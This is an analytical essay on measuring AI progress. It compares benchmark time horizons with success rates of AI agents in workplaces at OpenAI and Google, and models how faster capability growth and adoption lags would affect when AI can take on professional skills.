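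Coey expects employers to respond by reorganising the work. If a person takes over the two steps the agent is weak at, the agent can do the third. The employer then has a reason to make the rest of the job less messy so that AI can do more of it. AI could then take over most of the hours in a profession without matching the skills of anyone who practises it today.

### How long are AI's tasks in a real workplace?

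The technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (21 November 2026) that benchmark time horizons greatly overstate what AI can do at work. He based this on 80% horizons of 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons estimated from each model's ECI score were roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. He also argued that the gap is growing, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI rose far more slowly between June and October than the benchmarks would predict.

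OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check of both claims. The estimates in the table come from counting two-to-four-hour tasks as 2.8 hours long and four-to-eight-hour tasks as 5.7 hours long, then drawing METR's curve through the two points for each month.

| Month in 2026 | Success on 2–4 h tasks | Success on 4–8 h tasks | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
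| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | 133 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure for 80% success agrees with Naam's, although he also adjusted for unclear assignments and faulty tools. The table also supports his second claim, but only at 80% success. At 50% success, the horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is close to the benchmark rate. In October it was about what METR first measured for GPT-5 in August 2025, so by that measure AI in this workplace was a little over a year behind the benchmark.

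The slow growth at 80% is much less certain, because the calculation extends the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If the agents had succeeded at 15% of the longer tasks in March instead of 13%, the 80% horizon for that month would have been about 6 minutes and would have nearly tripled by October. Naam had more detailed monthly data, but an 80% horizon is sensitive to small errors in any data of this kind.

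Workplace and benchmark horizons also measure different things. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), bases its human times on people who know the field but not the particular task, while OpenAI's staff know their own projects. If familiarity accounts for a full factor of ten, the remaining gap would be only three- to fourfold, or about eight months of progress at the benchmark rate.

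OpenAI also measured success differently. For its September figures, an AI system judged whether each task had succeeded, estimated how long a person would have needed, and left out cases where the outcome was unclear. OpenAI revised its method for November. It warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. The success rates understate progress if researchers delegate harder work as the agents improve, but overstate it if they have learned what the agents are good at and delegate more of that.

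Working "without help" is also harder in an office than on a benchmark. METR's tasks come with clear instructions, while a researcher's request may be only a sentence long, and a new employee would ask what it meant. In OpenAI's September data, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Some of those interventions were probably corrections and others ordinary conversation, and the difference would matter a great deal to an employer.

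The evidence from Google is thinner because it covers a single period and so can't show a trend. In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research, and people remained involved even where AI had automated parts of it. This is consistent with Naam's conclusion but contrasts with METR's finding that the pace at Anthropic had doubled. The companies' methods differ too much to tell whether Anthropic is really ahead.

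People who rely on benchmark horizons can accept most of this. METR wrote in 2025 that it expected all benchmarks to be easier than real work in the same field, and Naam acknowledges that both METR and *AI 2027* had warned of a gap. He also grants that exponential growth closes large gaps quickly. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months.

That reply works only if horizons at work grow as fast as horizons on benchmarks. METR said in 2025 that it didn't know whether horizons on real tasks were shorter by a constant factor or grew at a different rate. The OpenAI data fit a constant factor fairly well at 50% success, but at 80% they fit slower growth at work. Employers usually need the higher reliability, so Naam's warning about the trend matters more than the 33-fold gap, though the warning rests on less than a year of data from one company.

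### A skill 42 points away

A hypothetical skill can illustrate how faster learning affects a workplace. In this example, AI matches human experts, by whichever standard the employer cares about, when the best ECI score is 42 points higher than today. Employers then need another two years to test the AI, reorganise the work and satisfy regulators. The 42 points and the two years are both invented, but for scale, 42 points is about twice the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

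| Pace of progress | Time until AI matches the skill | Time until employers use it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 points a year | 6 years | 8 years |
| 14 points a year | 3 years | 5 years |
| 28 points a year | 18 months | 3 years 6 months |
| 14 points a year at first, doubling every year | about 19 months | about 3 years 7 months |

The last row assumes a pace that starts at today's level and doubles every year. The best score then rises by 14 · (2^t − 1)/ln 2 points in t years, a gain that reaches 42 points when t is about 1.6. This is only a month or so later than if the pace doubled immediately and stayed there, so for a skill at this distance, it hardly matters whether acceleration is a single step or a continuing process. It matters more for a skill twice as far away, which would take about 28 months with continuing acceleration and three years with a single step.

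The two-year lag between AI matching a skill and employers using it makes these differences proportionally smaller. The slowest pace takes four times as long as a steady 28 points a year to match the skill, but only 2.3 times as long once the lag is included. Doubling today's pace halves the time until AI matches the skill but cuts the time until employers use it by only 30%. Someone choosing a career might therefore notice less difference between the forecasts than the forecasters do.

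But a fixed lag doesn't change the intervals between skills. Under the doubling pace, AI matches skills at 14, 28 and 42 points after about 9, 15 and 19 months, so the wait for the next skill shrinks from nine months to six and then to a little over four. Adding two years to each date delays all three skills but leaves the later waits unchanged. After the initial delay, AI would still arrive in these jobs at shorter and shorter intervals. The intervals at work would lengthen only if the lag were longer for the later skills, which is plausible if those skills involve patients, courts or heavy machinery. They would shrink further if employers learned from each change how to make the next one faster.

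No one has established where most professions lie on this scale, and a single profession can lie at several points, depending on the standard. By Naam's rule of thumb, the 80% time horizon doubles with every five ECI points. A 33-fold gap between benchmark tasks and the same kind of work in an office therefore corresponds to about 25 points, or almost two years at the current pace. The ECI is also based mostly on mathematics, programming and other digital tasks, so a model with a higher score may be no better at calming a frightened patient or repairing a boiler.

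To place a profession on the scale, researchers would have to give a representative sample of its work to models with very different ECI scores and measure how success rises with the score. They could start with GDPval's 44 occupations, which already have tasks and expert graders. The graders would also have to judge whether each piece of work was good enough to use, because a model's work can be worse than an expert's and still be usable.
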